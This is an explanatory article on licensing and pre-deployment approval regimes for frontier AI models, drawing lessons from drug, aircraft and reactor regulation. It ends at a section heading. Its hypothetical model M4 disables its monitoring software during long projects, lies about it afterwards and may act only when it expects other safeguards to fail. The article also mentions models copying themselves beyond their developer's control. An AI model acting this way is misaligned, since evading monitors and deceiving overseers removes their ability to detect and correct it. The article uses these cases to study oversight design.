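# Licensing and Pre-Deployment Approval of Frontier AI Models

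## What licensing and pre-deployment approval mean

A licensing or approval regime for artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of laws that bars companies from training, using or releasing their most capable models without permission from a public authority. Governments require similar permission for new medicines, aircraft, nuclear power plants and banks. The AI proposals mainly cover frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Without such a regime, the company that built a model decides for itself when the model is ready.

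Supporters of licensing worry about several dangers, including help with biological weapons and attacks on computer networks, that require a malicious user. Misalignment, in which a model pursues goals or behaves in ways that its developers did not intend, can cause harm without one. Much misalignment is a nuisance, such as a chatbot that flatters its users. But a model that runs software on a company's servers for days at a time, and hides some of what it does there, could cause a great deal of damage before anyone stopped it. Whether a license would prevent this depends on how such a model comes to be deployed.

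### Permission for a company, permission for a model

In public debate, people use "licensing" loosely to mean two things. A developer license permits a company to carry on an activity, such as training frontier models, as long as it keeps meeting certain conditions. A pre-deployment approval is permission to deploy one particular model, which an authority gives after reviewing the evidence about that model.

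Marlow, a hypothetical company, rents data centers from a cloud provider and plans to train a model called M4. Under a developer licensing system, Marlow must apply for a license before it starts training. The agency examines how the company guards its models against theft, who signs its risk assessments, and how it reports accidents. Once licensed, Marlow may train M4, and later M5 and M6, without asking again, as long as it keeps to the license's conditions. If it breaks them, the agency can withdraw the license, and Marlow must stop.

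Under pre-deployment approval, Marlow can train M4 without asking anyone, but it cannot put M4 into use until the agency approves it. Marlow runs the required tests and sends the results to the agency, which may approve M4, reject it, or approve it with limits. For example, the agency may allow M4 to answer questions but not to operate customers' computers unattended. The decision covers only M4, so M5 will need a separate application.

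A license alone still leaves Marlow to decide whether to deploy M4. With only an approval rule, M4 may sit on Marlow's servers for months before the agency sees anything, and during that time thieves could copy it and staff could use it. That is one reason Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, suggested licenses for development as a complement to licenses for deployment.

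The two can also be combined or split further. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes a version with three licenses, using Microsoft and OpenAI as an example. Microsoft would need one for the data centers, and OpenAI would need a second to train a model there and a third to offer the finished model to customers. The paper also describes a single license at deployment, with conditions that apply retroactively to training. Under that design, Marlow could be denied a license to release M4 because of lax security a year earlier.

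Many proposals for pre-deployment approval borrow from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new medicine may go on sale. In a draft essay, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Carpenter (2024) calls this approval regulation. The firm must experiment on its product before selling it, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow the sale. Requiring a business to pay a fee or file a form before it opens does not qualify. Much of the FDA's food regulation doesn't qualify either, because the agency inspects food products but generally doesn't require permission to sell a new one. Carpenter also says the main cost of the system comes from the experiments, not the agency's decision. If that carries over to AI, the burden on a company like Marlow depends mostly on which tests the law requires.

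### Arrangements that leave the decision with the developer

People often discuss licensing alongside several other policies meant to make frontier models safer. Those policies differ from licensing in who decides whether a model goes into use and in what happens if the government never responds.

| Arrangement | What it involves | Who decides on deployment | If the government stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
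| Pre-deployment approval | An authority reviews the evidence on each model | The authority | The model stays out of use |
| Developer license | An authority permits the company's activity, on conditions | The developer, unless a condition reserves the decision | An unlicensed company may not start; a licensed one goes ahead |
| Notification | The developer tells an authority about a model or a planned release | The developer | The release goes ahead |
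| Published safety framework | The developer states publicly how it will test for and limit risks | The developer | The release goes ahead |
| Audit | An outside party checks the developer against a standard | The developer | The release goes ahead |
| Voluntary government testing | The developer lets officials examine a model | The developer | The release goes ahead |
| Liability | Courts make the developer pay for harm | The developer | The release goes ahead |

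A notification rule is most like an approval rule when it includes a waiting period. Suppose Marlow must notify the agency sixty days before releasing M4, and the agency may object within that time. If the agency has too few staff to read the file, Marlow can release M4 when the sixty days end, while under an approval rule it would have to keep waiting. Approval therefore shifts the risk of a slow or confused regulator from the public to the developer.

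An audit can show the public whether Marlow follows its own safety framework or a legal standard. It does not give Marlow permission, though a law could make a clean audit a condition of a license. A published framework has a different weakness, because the developer usually writes the standard, applies it and can revise it.

Voluntary testing is harder to classify. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the US government's voluntary review of the company's forthcoming Astra model a "productive process". A company in that position can legally ignore what the officials find, but it may be afraid to, in which case the review works much like an approval rule without a statute behind it. To classify such a review, it is useful to ask whether the company could release the model over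 the government's objection without repercussions.

Liability discourages carelessness through the threat of having to pay damages later. It may well make Marlow careful, but no court will look at M4 until it has hurt someone. Smith attributes support for licensing largely to the concern that some harms from advanced AI could be too severe for a system that acts only afterwards. Carpenter points out that approval rules coexist with liability and other forms of regulation in many industries, though not always smoothly.

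### The acceptance decision and two routes to a bad one

Any company that releases a model has made an acceptance decision, meaning it has decided, explicitly or by default, that the remaining risk is low enough. Tests inform this decision, but somebody still has to judge whether the results are good enough.

At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Christopher Coons asked Altman how OpenAI decides that a model is safe enough to deploy. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Altman replied that a model must meet "a bar of safety" before release. He said OpenAI had spent well over six months on GPT-4 after training it, and that part of that work was "deciding also what the standards were going to be". OpenAI therefore set the standards and then judged its own model against them. An approval regime would give at least the judging to a public authority.

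A dangerously misaligned model can get past whoever makes this decision in two ways.

In the undetected misalignment route, a misaligned model goes into use because nobody found the problem. Marlow tests M4 on tasks that take an hour, and M4 does them honestly. Customers then give it week-long projects. On long projects, M4 sometimes switches off its monitoring software because the monitoring slows it down, but no one at Marlow has ever seen it do this.

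When risk is knowingly accepted, the decision maker has seen evidence of danger and deploys the model anyway. Suppose Marlow's testers do run week-long projects, and in 4 of 200 they catch M4 disabling the monitor and lying about it afterwards. A fix would take three months, and a competitor is about to launch a similar model. Marlow's chief executive reads the testers' report and approves the release.

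The boundary is less sharp in real companies than in these examples, because people under pressure can dismiss a bad result as a quirk of the test. But the distinction matters for what a license can do. Moving the acceptance decision to a regulator directly addresses the problem in the second story, provided that the testers' report reaches the regulator and the regulator is stricter than the chief executive. In the first story there is no report, and a new decision maker with the same evidence would probably make the same mistake. A regulator helps there only by making someone look where Marlow did not.

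### Where the idea came from

*An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2016) is an early and detailed proposal to require a federal agency's approval before anyone could sell or distribute certain complex and dangerous algorithms. The developer would have to show that the algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use, and that there were satisfactory measures against harmful misuse.

Tutt used the FDA's history to argue that the United States should set up the agency for algorithms before a disaster similar to one in 1937. That year, a Tennessee manufacturer sold an antibacterial medicine mixed with diethylene glycol, a poison, without testing it for toxicity. More than a hundred people died, many of them children, and the following year Congress gave the FDA authority to review drugs before sale.

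Under the proposal, the developer of a self-driving car, for example, might have to show with 95% statistical confidence that the car would be involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, a figure drawn from the safety record of human drivers in 2012. The agency could also approve a driving algorithm for highways only. Frontier models fit this scheme badly because they have no single intended use, and there is no equivalent of deaths per mile for a model that might deceive its operators. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, list the difficulty of defining the regulated product among the weak points of the FDA analogy. They add that the harms from AI are so uncertain that it may be hard to assign probabilities to them.

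Licensing reached a much wider audience at the May 2023 hearing. Asked for specific reforms, Altman proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the license. He also wanted independent audits and tests that a model must pass before deployment, such as a test of whether it can copy itself out of its developer's control. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and a critic of the industry's methods, asked for a safety review like the FDA's before widespread deployment, and for an agency able to recall models afterwards. Marcus said that to get a license, a developer should have to make a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) and explain why the benefits outweigh the harms. Altman's agency would thus have started by licensing companies, while Marcus's would have started by reviewing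 products, although Altman's tests would also have been a form of approval.

Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed, saying that existing agencies could handle much of the regulation and that rules should apply to the uses of AI, not the underlying technology. When Senator Lindsey Graham pressed her, comparing AI to nuclear power plants, she conceded that some tools might need a license. Altman told the senators that licensing was meant for much more powerful future systems, not the models of 2023.

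Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reported that Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced an outline for a law on September 8, 2023. The text from Blumenthal's office would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a license, a company would have to maintain programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. The oversight body could audit applicants, and its staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules. The outline would also let private citizens sue over harms.

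The outline describes a developer license. It requires a company to test its models before deployment, but it does not require the oversight body to approve the results. Marlow could satisfy every listed condition, see M4 disable its monitor in testing, and still make the acceptance decision itself. The outline is too short to show whether the senators wanted that, and a full bill might have settled it differently.

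### The case for permission in advance

One argument for requiring approval before deployment is that some harm cannot be undone. A regulator can take a dangerous medicine off the market, but no one can recall an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, or a model that a foreign government has stolen. The argument is weaker for a model that customers reach only through the developer's servers, since the developer can switch it off. In that case, the argument depends on how much damage the model could do before anyone noticed, and whether it had copied itself elsewhere by then.

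Altman argued to the senators for early release because society learns to handle AI by using it, and a very powerful system built in secret and released all at once would go badly. Losing that chance to learn is a drawback of any rule that delays deployment. But Altman was describing release "while these systems are still relatively weak". According to Axios, by September 2026 OpenAI had rated Astra "critical" for cyber capability on its own scale, the first of its models to reach that level.

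Another argument for approval is that developers know more about their models than customers and bystanders do. A developer has trained the model, watched it fail and read the internal test reports, while everyone else sees only the finished product. Tutt argued that people can judge the safety of most products for themselves but need an expert regulator for opaque and complex ones. People may also struggle to trace a harm back to an algorithm, which slows down the courts. These problems support approval only if the regulator learns what the developer knows. Smith observed in January 2024 that most people who understand machine learning well work for companies or universities, and that the federal government has too few of them. The FDA gets around a similar disadvantage by following a drug's trials on roughly the same schedule as the company. The case for approval therefore depends as much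 on the duty to produce and share evidence as on the regulator's power to block a release.

A developer collects the revenue from a release, but most of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. A company worth $100 billion cannot pay for $1 trillion of damage, whatever a court orders, so even a rational company will accept some risks that are bad for society. A regulator earns nothing from the launch and takes the blame if things go wrong. Carpenter therefore expects the regulator to set a higher bar than the firm would, which gives firms a reason to run more experiments. Drug companies also have good reason not to mislead the regulator about one product because they will need approval for the next, and the same incentive might apply to AI developers.

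The industry's support did not last. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate hearing that requiring developers to have their systems vetted before release would be "disastrous", according to Tech Policy Press. The idea returned to US politics a year later. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said new models should be proven safe before release, "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). In July another White House adviser ruled out formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). By October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) described the administration's unpublished framework as a licensing system in all but name.

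## How drugs, aircraft and reactors are approved

Three US agencies already decide whether a dangerous product may go into use, and most licensing proposals for AI borrow from at least one of them. The FDA approves drugs, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors. The agencies rely on different kinds of evidence. A drug company can give its product to a few thousand people and measure the effects. An aircraft maker can't test enough airliners to destruction to measure a failure rate, so its engineers calculate one, mostly from tests on parts. The designer of a new reactor depends even more on calculation.

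### Two disasters and two drug laws

The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 barred companies from selling adulterated or mislabeled drugs across state lines. But it did not require them to show that a drug was safe before selling it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*. S.E. Massengill, the company behind the 1937 poisonings, therefore broke no law by skipping toxicity tests on its new medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving AI models, reports that the company's laboratory tested the medicine only for flavor, appearance and fragrance before the company shipped 633 crates. A month later doctors in Oklahoma reported deaths, and an American Medical Association laboratory became the first to test the product for toxicity. The FDA sent out nearly all of its inspectors and chemists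 to retrieve what was left.

A 1938 US law required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The drug could go on sale if the FDA did not object within sixty days. Under the definitions used for AI, this was a notification rule with a waiting period.

The sedative thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 and caused severe birth defects in thousands of children whose mothers took it. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who received the US application in 1960, found the safety evidence too thin. She kept asking for more, and each request restarted the sixty-day clock. The drug never went on sale in the United States, but the law let companies give unapproved drugs to doctors for testing with little oversight. More than a thousand American doctors received thalidomide that way, and *Certified Safe* puts the number of affected births in the country at 17.

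Congress responded in 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris amendments, which required companies to show that a drug was effective as well as safe. The amendments also gave the FDA control over human trials. The FDA had 180 days to decide on an application, and a drug could no longer go on sale automatically if the agency missed that deadline.

Both cases are relevant to misaligned models. Nobody had looked for the danger in Elixir Sulfanilamide, and a simple animal test would have found it. A law that requires companies to test for such dangers is enough to prevent a repeat. Thalidomide was a harder case because the manufacturer's own tests had missed the birth defects, and Kelsey did not know about them when she first refused the application. She kept the drug off the market because the evidence did not satisfy her and the law let her keep asking for more. A strict reviewer can sometimes stop a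 danger that nobody has identified yet, if the product stays out of use while questions remain open.

### From animal tests to the pharmacy

A company must file an investigational new drug application before it tests a drug on people. The application includes the results of animal tests, information about manufacturing and a plan for each study. The FDA has 30 days to object. It can put the study on hold if, for example, volunteers would face unreasonable risk, but it rarely does. The FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) describes a proposed pilot program meant to shorten this stage. Companies would prepare applications with research institutions and submit them in parts.

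Human trials then proceed in three phases. The FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, gives typical figures for each. Phase 1 lasts several months and involves 20 to 100 people, usually healthy volunteers. Researchers gradually raise the dose to find how much the body can tolerate, and about 70% of drugs move on. Phase 2 tests the drug in up to several hundred patients over several months to two years, and about a third of drugs continue. Phase 3 involves 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years, and 25% to 30% of drugs pass. Together, these rates imply that about 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter human trials get through all three phases.

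Even a large trial can miss a rare side effect. If 3,000 people take a drug and none suffers liver failure, the trial shows with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000 (by rule of thumb, three divided by the number of people). A drug that kills 1 patient in 20,000 would probably pass such a trial.

After the trials, the company submits a new drug application with the results, a description of its manufacturing and a proposed label. FDA scientists check whether the benefits outweigh the risks, whether the label is right, and whether the factory can make the drug consistently. By statute they have 180 days, unless the agency and the company agree on more. In practice the agency aims to finish a standard review in about ten months and a priority review in about six. For drugs with a new active ingredient, it counts from a filing date 60 days after submission, so a standard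 review takes about a year. The FDA aims to meet that goal for 90% of applications. If the company has left something out, the FDA pauses the review period until it receives the missing information.

The FDA approves most drug applications in the first round of review. Of those filed the year before, it approved 76% of priority applications and 68% of standard ones in that round, according to preliminary figures in its *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025. Most bad drugs have dropped out by this stage, so the high rates don't mean the agency is lax. The regime has its effect largely by making companies run trials they would not otherwise have run.

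By the FDA's typical figures, the three phases take roughly two to seven years if run one after another. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, cites a 2025 RAND analysis of 38 drugs approved in 2019, which found a median development cost of $708 million, including failed candidates and the cost of capital. The median direct cost was about $150 million.

### What counts as proof for a drug

By law, the FDA may approve a drug only if it finds the drug safe and there is "substantial evidence" that it works. Substantial evidence means well-controlled studies from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug does what its label says, according to the definition quoted in the FDA's draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). All drugs have side effects, so "safe" means that the benefits outweigh the known and potential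 risks, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS)* (2018) explains. The FDA may therefore approve a cancer drug that sometimes damages the heart but would reject a headache pill with the same side effect.

For decades the FDA usually took "substantial evidence" to mean two convincing trials. In February 2026 two of its top officials announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) that one would normally be enough if other evidence supported it. They pointed out that Congress had allowed this since 1997. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, reported that former senior officials were concerned about how the agency had developed and announced the policy. The draft guidance followed in June, with comments due by September 22. The law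 firm Arnold & Porter (2026), in *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness*, noted that the statute had not changed but thought the draft might shift the burden onto the FDA to justify asking for a second trial.

At the usual statistical threshold, a useless drug has a 2.5% (1 in 40) chance of passing one trial by luck and a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two independent trials. Under the new default, other evidence, such as trials of similar drugs or records of how patients fare without treatment, has to make up for the missing second trial.

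The FDA also says in the draft that the right threshold depends on how likely the drug was to work before the trial. If 100 of 1,000 drugs work and a trial detects 90% of those, 90 good drugs pass, along with about 22 of the 900 useless ones, so about a fifth of the drugs that pass are useless. If 500 of the 1,000 worked, less than 3% of those that passed would be useless. Similarly, a clean result on an AI model's safety test is less reassuring when there was already good reason to expect a problem.

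An AI regulator could change its standard in the same way. If the law requires something like "substantial evidence" of safety, officials can later halve the number of required tests without a vote in Congress.

### After a drug goes on sale

The FDA keeps collecting evidence after approval because trials miss rare side effects. Manufacturers must report the harms they learn about, and doctors and patients can report them too. The agency can demand further studies, change the label, restrict who may distribute the drug, or take it off the market.

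Follow-up after approval is the weak part of the system. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further research. Carpenter cites a later study in which more than seven in ten such commitments, for drugs approved between 2013 and 2016, were late by the end of 2020. A company has a strong reason to finish a trial when it can't sell the product until the trial is done, and much less reason to hurry once the product is earning money. An AI regulator that approved a model on condition of later testing should expect similar delays.

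### Aircraft

An aircraft maker and the FAA first settle the certification basis, the list of requirements the design must meet. Most come from the safety rules in force on the application date. If the design has a feature that those rules do not cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it, as it did for the lithium-ion batteries on Boeing's 787.

The maker then proposes how it will show compliance with each requirement, by test, analysis or inspection. For example, a wing must hold for three seconds under one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. The maker of a large airliner must also show that everyone on board can get out within 90 seconds using half the exits. FAA engineers, or employees of the maker authorized to act for the agency, examine the results and make a formal finding of compliance. Letting the maker's employees do this drew heavy criticism after the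 two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

The FAA issues separate certificates for an aircraft's design and its production. A type certificate covers the design and is similar to pre-deployment approval of a model. A production certificate confirms that the company can build aircraft that match the design, and is more like a developer license. Each finished aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate.

The best-known numerical standard in aviation applies to failures that could destroy the aircraft. FAA rules require these to be "extremely improbable", which the agency interprets in its guidance as about one in a billion per flight hour. The figure comes from a rough calculation. Historically, serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and about a tenth of them came from failures in aircraft systems. To do no worse, a new aircraft should have fewer than one such accident per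 10 million hours. The FAA assumed an airliner has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them, which gives one in a billion for each.

The standard applies to each type of failure, not to the aircraft as a whole, and is strict enough that most such failures should never happen to any aircraft of a given design. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, accumulates 90 million flight hours. If a failure has a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring per flight hour, the chance that it occurs in that time is about 9%.

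Nobody can test directly for a failure rate of one in a billion hours, because a single aircraft would need about 114,000 years to fly that long. Engineers instead measure how often the parts fail and combine the results. If the main flight computer fails once in 100,000 hours, the backup fails once in 10,000, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But if 1% of the main computer's failures come from a design flaw that the backup shares, the pair will fail together once in 10 million hours, which is a hundred times too often. Since 2024 the rule has also forbidden designs in which any single failure could be catastrophic, however small its calculated probability.

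Software does not fit this method. A program does not wear out at a measurable rate, and the FAA has long accepted in its guidance that engineers cannot estimate how many errors remain in finished software. The agency therefore looks at how carefully the company wrote, checked and documented the software, with the strictest requirements for software whose failure could destroy the aircraft. Engineers can trace each line of aviation software to a written requirement. An AI regulator tempted to take the same approach could not rely on such tracing, because nobody writes the internal rules that a frontier model learns in training. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, has warned that an FDA for AI could turn into "check-box certification", and that risk seems greatest when a regulator inspects paperwork because it cannot measure the product.

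The Boeing 787's batteries show how wrong a calculated probability can be. Boeing had estimated that a battery would emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours, according to the National Transportation Safety Board. In January 2013, before the fleet had flown 100,000 hours, two batteries failed within ten days. One caught fire on the ground in Boston, and the other forced an emergency landing in Japan. The FAA grounded the American 787s with an airworthiness directive, an order that requires owners to correct an unsafe condition, and other countries grounded theirs. Flights resumed that spring after Boeing redesigned the battery installation. Nobody died, largely because pilots and inspectors could recognize the problem and regulators could stop the whole fleet.

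The FAA sets no fixed deadline for its decisions. Boeing applied for the 787's type certificate in 2003 and received it in August 2011. The cost of certification is hard to separate from the cost of developing the aircraft, since a sensible manufacturer would run many of the same tests anyway. For small recreational aircraft, the FAA has long accepted the maker's own declaration that the aircraft meets an industry standard, and it widened that category in July 2025.

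*Certified Safe* credits certification for the safety record of American commercial aviation, with two deaths since 2010 and more than ten million flights a year. That count dates from 2024, before an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, though the airliner's design was not at fault. Pilot training, air traffic control and the investigation of past accidents also contributed greatly to the record, and frontier AI has little that corresponds to them.

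### Reactors

A company that wants to run a nuclear power plant can apply to the NRC in two steps. It first gets a construction permit, often before the design is complete, and later an operating license. Investors risk building the plant and then failing to get permission to run it. Since 1989 a company has been able to apply instead for a combined license, which covers construction and operation. Before loading fuel, the company must still show that the finished plant passes the inspections and tests listed in the license. The NRC can also certify a standard design in advance, so that a company that later wants to build it does not have to argue about the design again.

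By law, the NRC must have "reasonable assurance" that the plant will adequately protect the public. Unlike the FDA, it may not accept less than adequate protection in exchange for large benefits. Designers must show that the plant can withstand a set of specified accidents, such as a break in a major cooling pipe.

They also carry out a probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often the core would be damaged by any route. The analysts start with an event that could lead to an accident and follow what happens if each safeguard works or fails. Suppose a plant loses outside electricity once every 20 years, its emergency generators all fail to start 1 time in 1,000, and the crew fails to restore power in time in 1 of 10 such cases. The probability that this sequence damages the core in a given year would be 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.1, or 5 in a million. The analysts do this for many sequences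 and add up the results.

The NRC set safety goals in 1986 to judge such numbers against. An accident at a plant should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' risk of accidental death from other causes, and the same percentage applies to their risk of dying of cancer. Americans' chance of accidental death was about 5 in 10,000 a year at the time, so the limit for a plant's neighbor is about 1 in 2 million a year. In practice, NRC staff mostly use a simpler benchmark, under which a reactor should suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation. These goals guide the commission's rules and decisions, but meeting them does not by itself earn a license.

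The actual record is somewhat worse than that benchmark. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and five have suffered severe core damage, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. The comparison is crude because the designs and regulators differed. But at Fukushima a single flood knocked out the main power equipment and most of the backups together, which is the kind of failure that multiplying the probabilities of separate failures misses.

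At the end of 2016, NuScale Power applied for certification of its small modular reactor, the first of its kind to go through the process. The company says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work preparing the application. NRC staff finished their technical review in August 2020, and the commission completed the certification in January 2023, six years after the application. NuScale's analysts put the chance of core damage from internal failures at less than one in a billion per year for each reactor. Nobody had built one, so no operating experience could confirm that figure. The commission also left three technical questions for whoever builds the plant to resolve, including whether the steam generator tubes would hold up.

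By the time the certificate arrived, NuScale no longer wanted to sell that version. It had raised the output of each unit from 50 to 77 megawatts and needed a new approval, which it received in May 2025, after a review of less than two years. This problem would be much worse for frontier models, because a developer may replace one within months. In a May 2025 executive order, President Trump told the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months, which would still be longer than many frontier models stay in use.

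Once a plant is running, NRC inspectors work there permanently. The commission can order changes or shut the plant down, and after Fukushima it ordered American plants to prepare for a long loss of all normal power.

### Where frontier models fit badly

| | New drug | Airliner | Reactor | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure data | Trials on thousands of people, then reports from patients | Decades of accident reports and records of part failures | Good records for parts, few severe accidents | Plentiful test results, almost no data on the worst harms |
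| Stable design | The molecule stays the same | Major changes need FAA approval | The license restricts changes | Developers retrain models, and customers connect them to new tools |
| Known mechanism | Sometimes unclear, but trials measure the effects | Well understood, apart from complex software | Well understood, though analysts can overlook a route to an accident | Researchers can explain only part of a model's behavior |
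| Reversibility | A recall stops further use | Regulators can ground a fleet within hours | Operators can shut down, but contamination may last decades | A developer can switch off a model on its own servers, but cannot recall downloaded or stolen copies |

The FDA has approved many drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understood, because a good trial shows what a drug does without having to explain why. Aircraft engineers understand their machines well enough to predict failures too rare to observe. With frontier models, regulators would have only weak trial evidence and a limited understanding of how the models work. Carpenter and Ezell judged the lack of large samples and well-defined risks to be perhaps the greatest obstacle to FDA-style approval.

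They also doubt that a regulator can define what it is approving. The FDA can pool the experience of thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule, but a model's behavior can change after further training, or after a customer embeds it in software that lets it act on its own. If Marlow, the hypothetical developer, retrains M4 every few weeks, somebody has to decide whether each version is a new product. According to Carpenter, a broad definition could flood the agency with so many models that it missed the dangerous ones, while a narrow definition would let some dangerous ones avoid review.

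Aviation has a partial answer to the problem of changes after approval. The FAA distinguishes minor changes from major ones and requires a new certificate if a change is large enough. Manufacturers have an incentive to present a new aircraft as a variation on an old one, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX. Still, similar rules would give a regulator a way to handle Marlow's own updates. They would be less useful for changes by Marlow's customers, who may number in the thousands and usually know much less about the model than Marlow does.

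Carpenter and Ezell's objection about deep uncertainty is more serious. For some dangers, people can list what might go wrong but have no basis for assigning probabilities, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. There may be other harms that nobody has thought of. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the US regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac stress-tested the two mortgage companies, but not for a severe enough fall in house prices.

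Carpenter makes the difficulty precise with a simple model from insurance. If N accidents happen in a given period and the harm from each one is Y, the total harm X is:

X = Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N

To estimate X, a regulator needs to know how often accidents happen and how bad they tend to be. Doctors have good information on both for liver damage from a drug. One of Carpenter's examples for AI is a misaligned system that takes control of a power grid. Nobody has data on how often that would happen or how much harm it would do.

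The NRC licenses reactors without a large sample of meltdowns. It divides an accident into steps and estimates the probability of each one. Marlow could try the same. In testing, M4 disabled its monitor in 4 of 200 long projects, or 2%. If a second monitor misses 1 such case in 100, and staff reading the logs miss 1 in 10 of those, then M4 would disable its monitor undetected in 1 project in 50,000. But this calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently, and a model that is hiding its behavior, unlike a faulty pump, might act only when it expects the other safeguards to fail. The true figure could then be anywhere up to 2%, or higher if M4 behaved better in tests than it does for customers.

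Somebody can always imagine a scenario in which a model ends the world, and Carpenter and Ezell argue that this alone should not lead a regulator to the most restrictive response. The regulator still has to set a standard of proof, but neither the FDA's trial statistics nor the FAA's one-in-a-billion figure transfers directly to AI models.

A remaining objection is that the harm from a frontier model can spread far beyond its user. A drug's side effects mostly hurt the patient, who also hopes to benefit from the drug, so the FDA can reasonably weigh the benefits against the risks. A model that copied itself onto other companies' computers would harm people who had never used it and gained nothing from it. The NRC's approach suits this case better, because its safety goals limit the risk to a plant's neighbors whether or not they buy the plant's electricity.

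Foreign rules also matter more when harm can spread across borders. If developers moved to a country with weaker requirements, Americans would still be exposed to the models they built there. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think that international agreement on minimum standards matters far more for AI than for medicines. They also cite some evidence against the fear that countries will compete to have the weakest rules. European drug regulators once required less than the FDA but gradually moved toward the American standard.

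Drug approval also depends on many people outside the FDA. Doctors decide who gets a drug, and insurers generally pay only for recognized treatments, so an unapproved medicine is hard to sell widely. Banking oversight also relies on a large workforce, with governments employing more than 60,000 bank examiners. AI has no comparable network so far. Another difference is that a drug that fails its trials does little harm in storage, while an AI model that is denied approval remains a target for theft.

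### What carries over

Large trials are much easier to run on AI models than on drugs. To rule out a side effect that occurs in more than 1 person in 10,000, a drug company would need 30,000 volunteers, which would be very expensive and put them in some danger. Marlow can run M4 through 30,000 simulated projects without endangering anyone, and repeat the tests for each new version. The results apply to real use only if the projects resemble it and M4 behaves in them as it would with customers. But if a misaligned model misbehaves rarely and openly, a regulator could require enough tests to find the misbehavior, and many developers would probably run fewer tests without that requirement.

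A drug company needs permission before it tests a new drug on even twenty people, and thalidomide shows why. For a frontier model, the equivalent of those early trials includes the developer's own internal use of it. A regime that applied only at public release would leave the same gap as American law before 1962, when companies could test new drugs on people without permission.

An AI regulator could borrow the agreed certification basis from aviation. A company that sets its standards while deciding whether to release a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, can adjust them to fit its results. *Certified Safe* proposes that the regulator specify the requirements while the model is still in training, and that the developer plan an experiment to meet each one. It acknowledges that writing requirements specific and complete enough to guarantee that a model is ready is an obstacle. The 787's battery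 failures suggest that requirements will have gaps even in a mature field, so the regulator would also need something like an airworthiness directive. If a model runs only on the developer's servers, such an order could take effect faster than any grounding of aircraft.

Carpenter and Ezell think the AI industry's structure may make an approval system easier to manage. Drug approval is manageable partly because the number of firms is limited. Similarly, few companies can afford to train a frontier model. Training also requires so much computing power that data center owners may notice an undeclared project. Cheaper training methods would weaken both advantages.

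The authors also point out that the existing regimes developed slowly. Drug regulation took most of a century to reach its current form and relied on advances in pharmacology and statistics that regulators did not control. The authors suggest that governments could learn from lighter rules first, such as mandatory registration and incident reports, while methods for testing models improve. They acknowledge that this plan has a problem because the most severe AI accidents might be hard to recover from, whereas inspectors in 1937 could end the disaster by collecting the remaining bottles.

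## Which developers and models would need permission

Thousands of companies train or adjust AI models, and nearly all of the resulting models are harmless. A licensing law therefore needs a trigger, a test that decides which developers and models it covers. Most proposals base the trigger on the computation used in training, the model's measured capability, the developer's revenue or research spending, or a combination of them. These criteria pick out models that could do serious damage if they were misaligned, but someone still has to check whether they are.

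### Computation, capability and money

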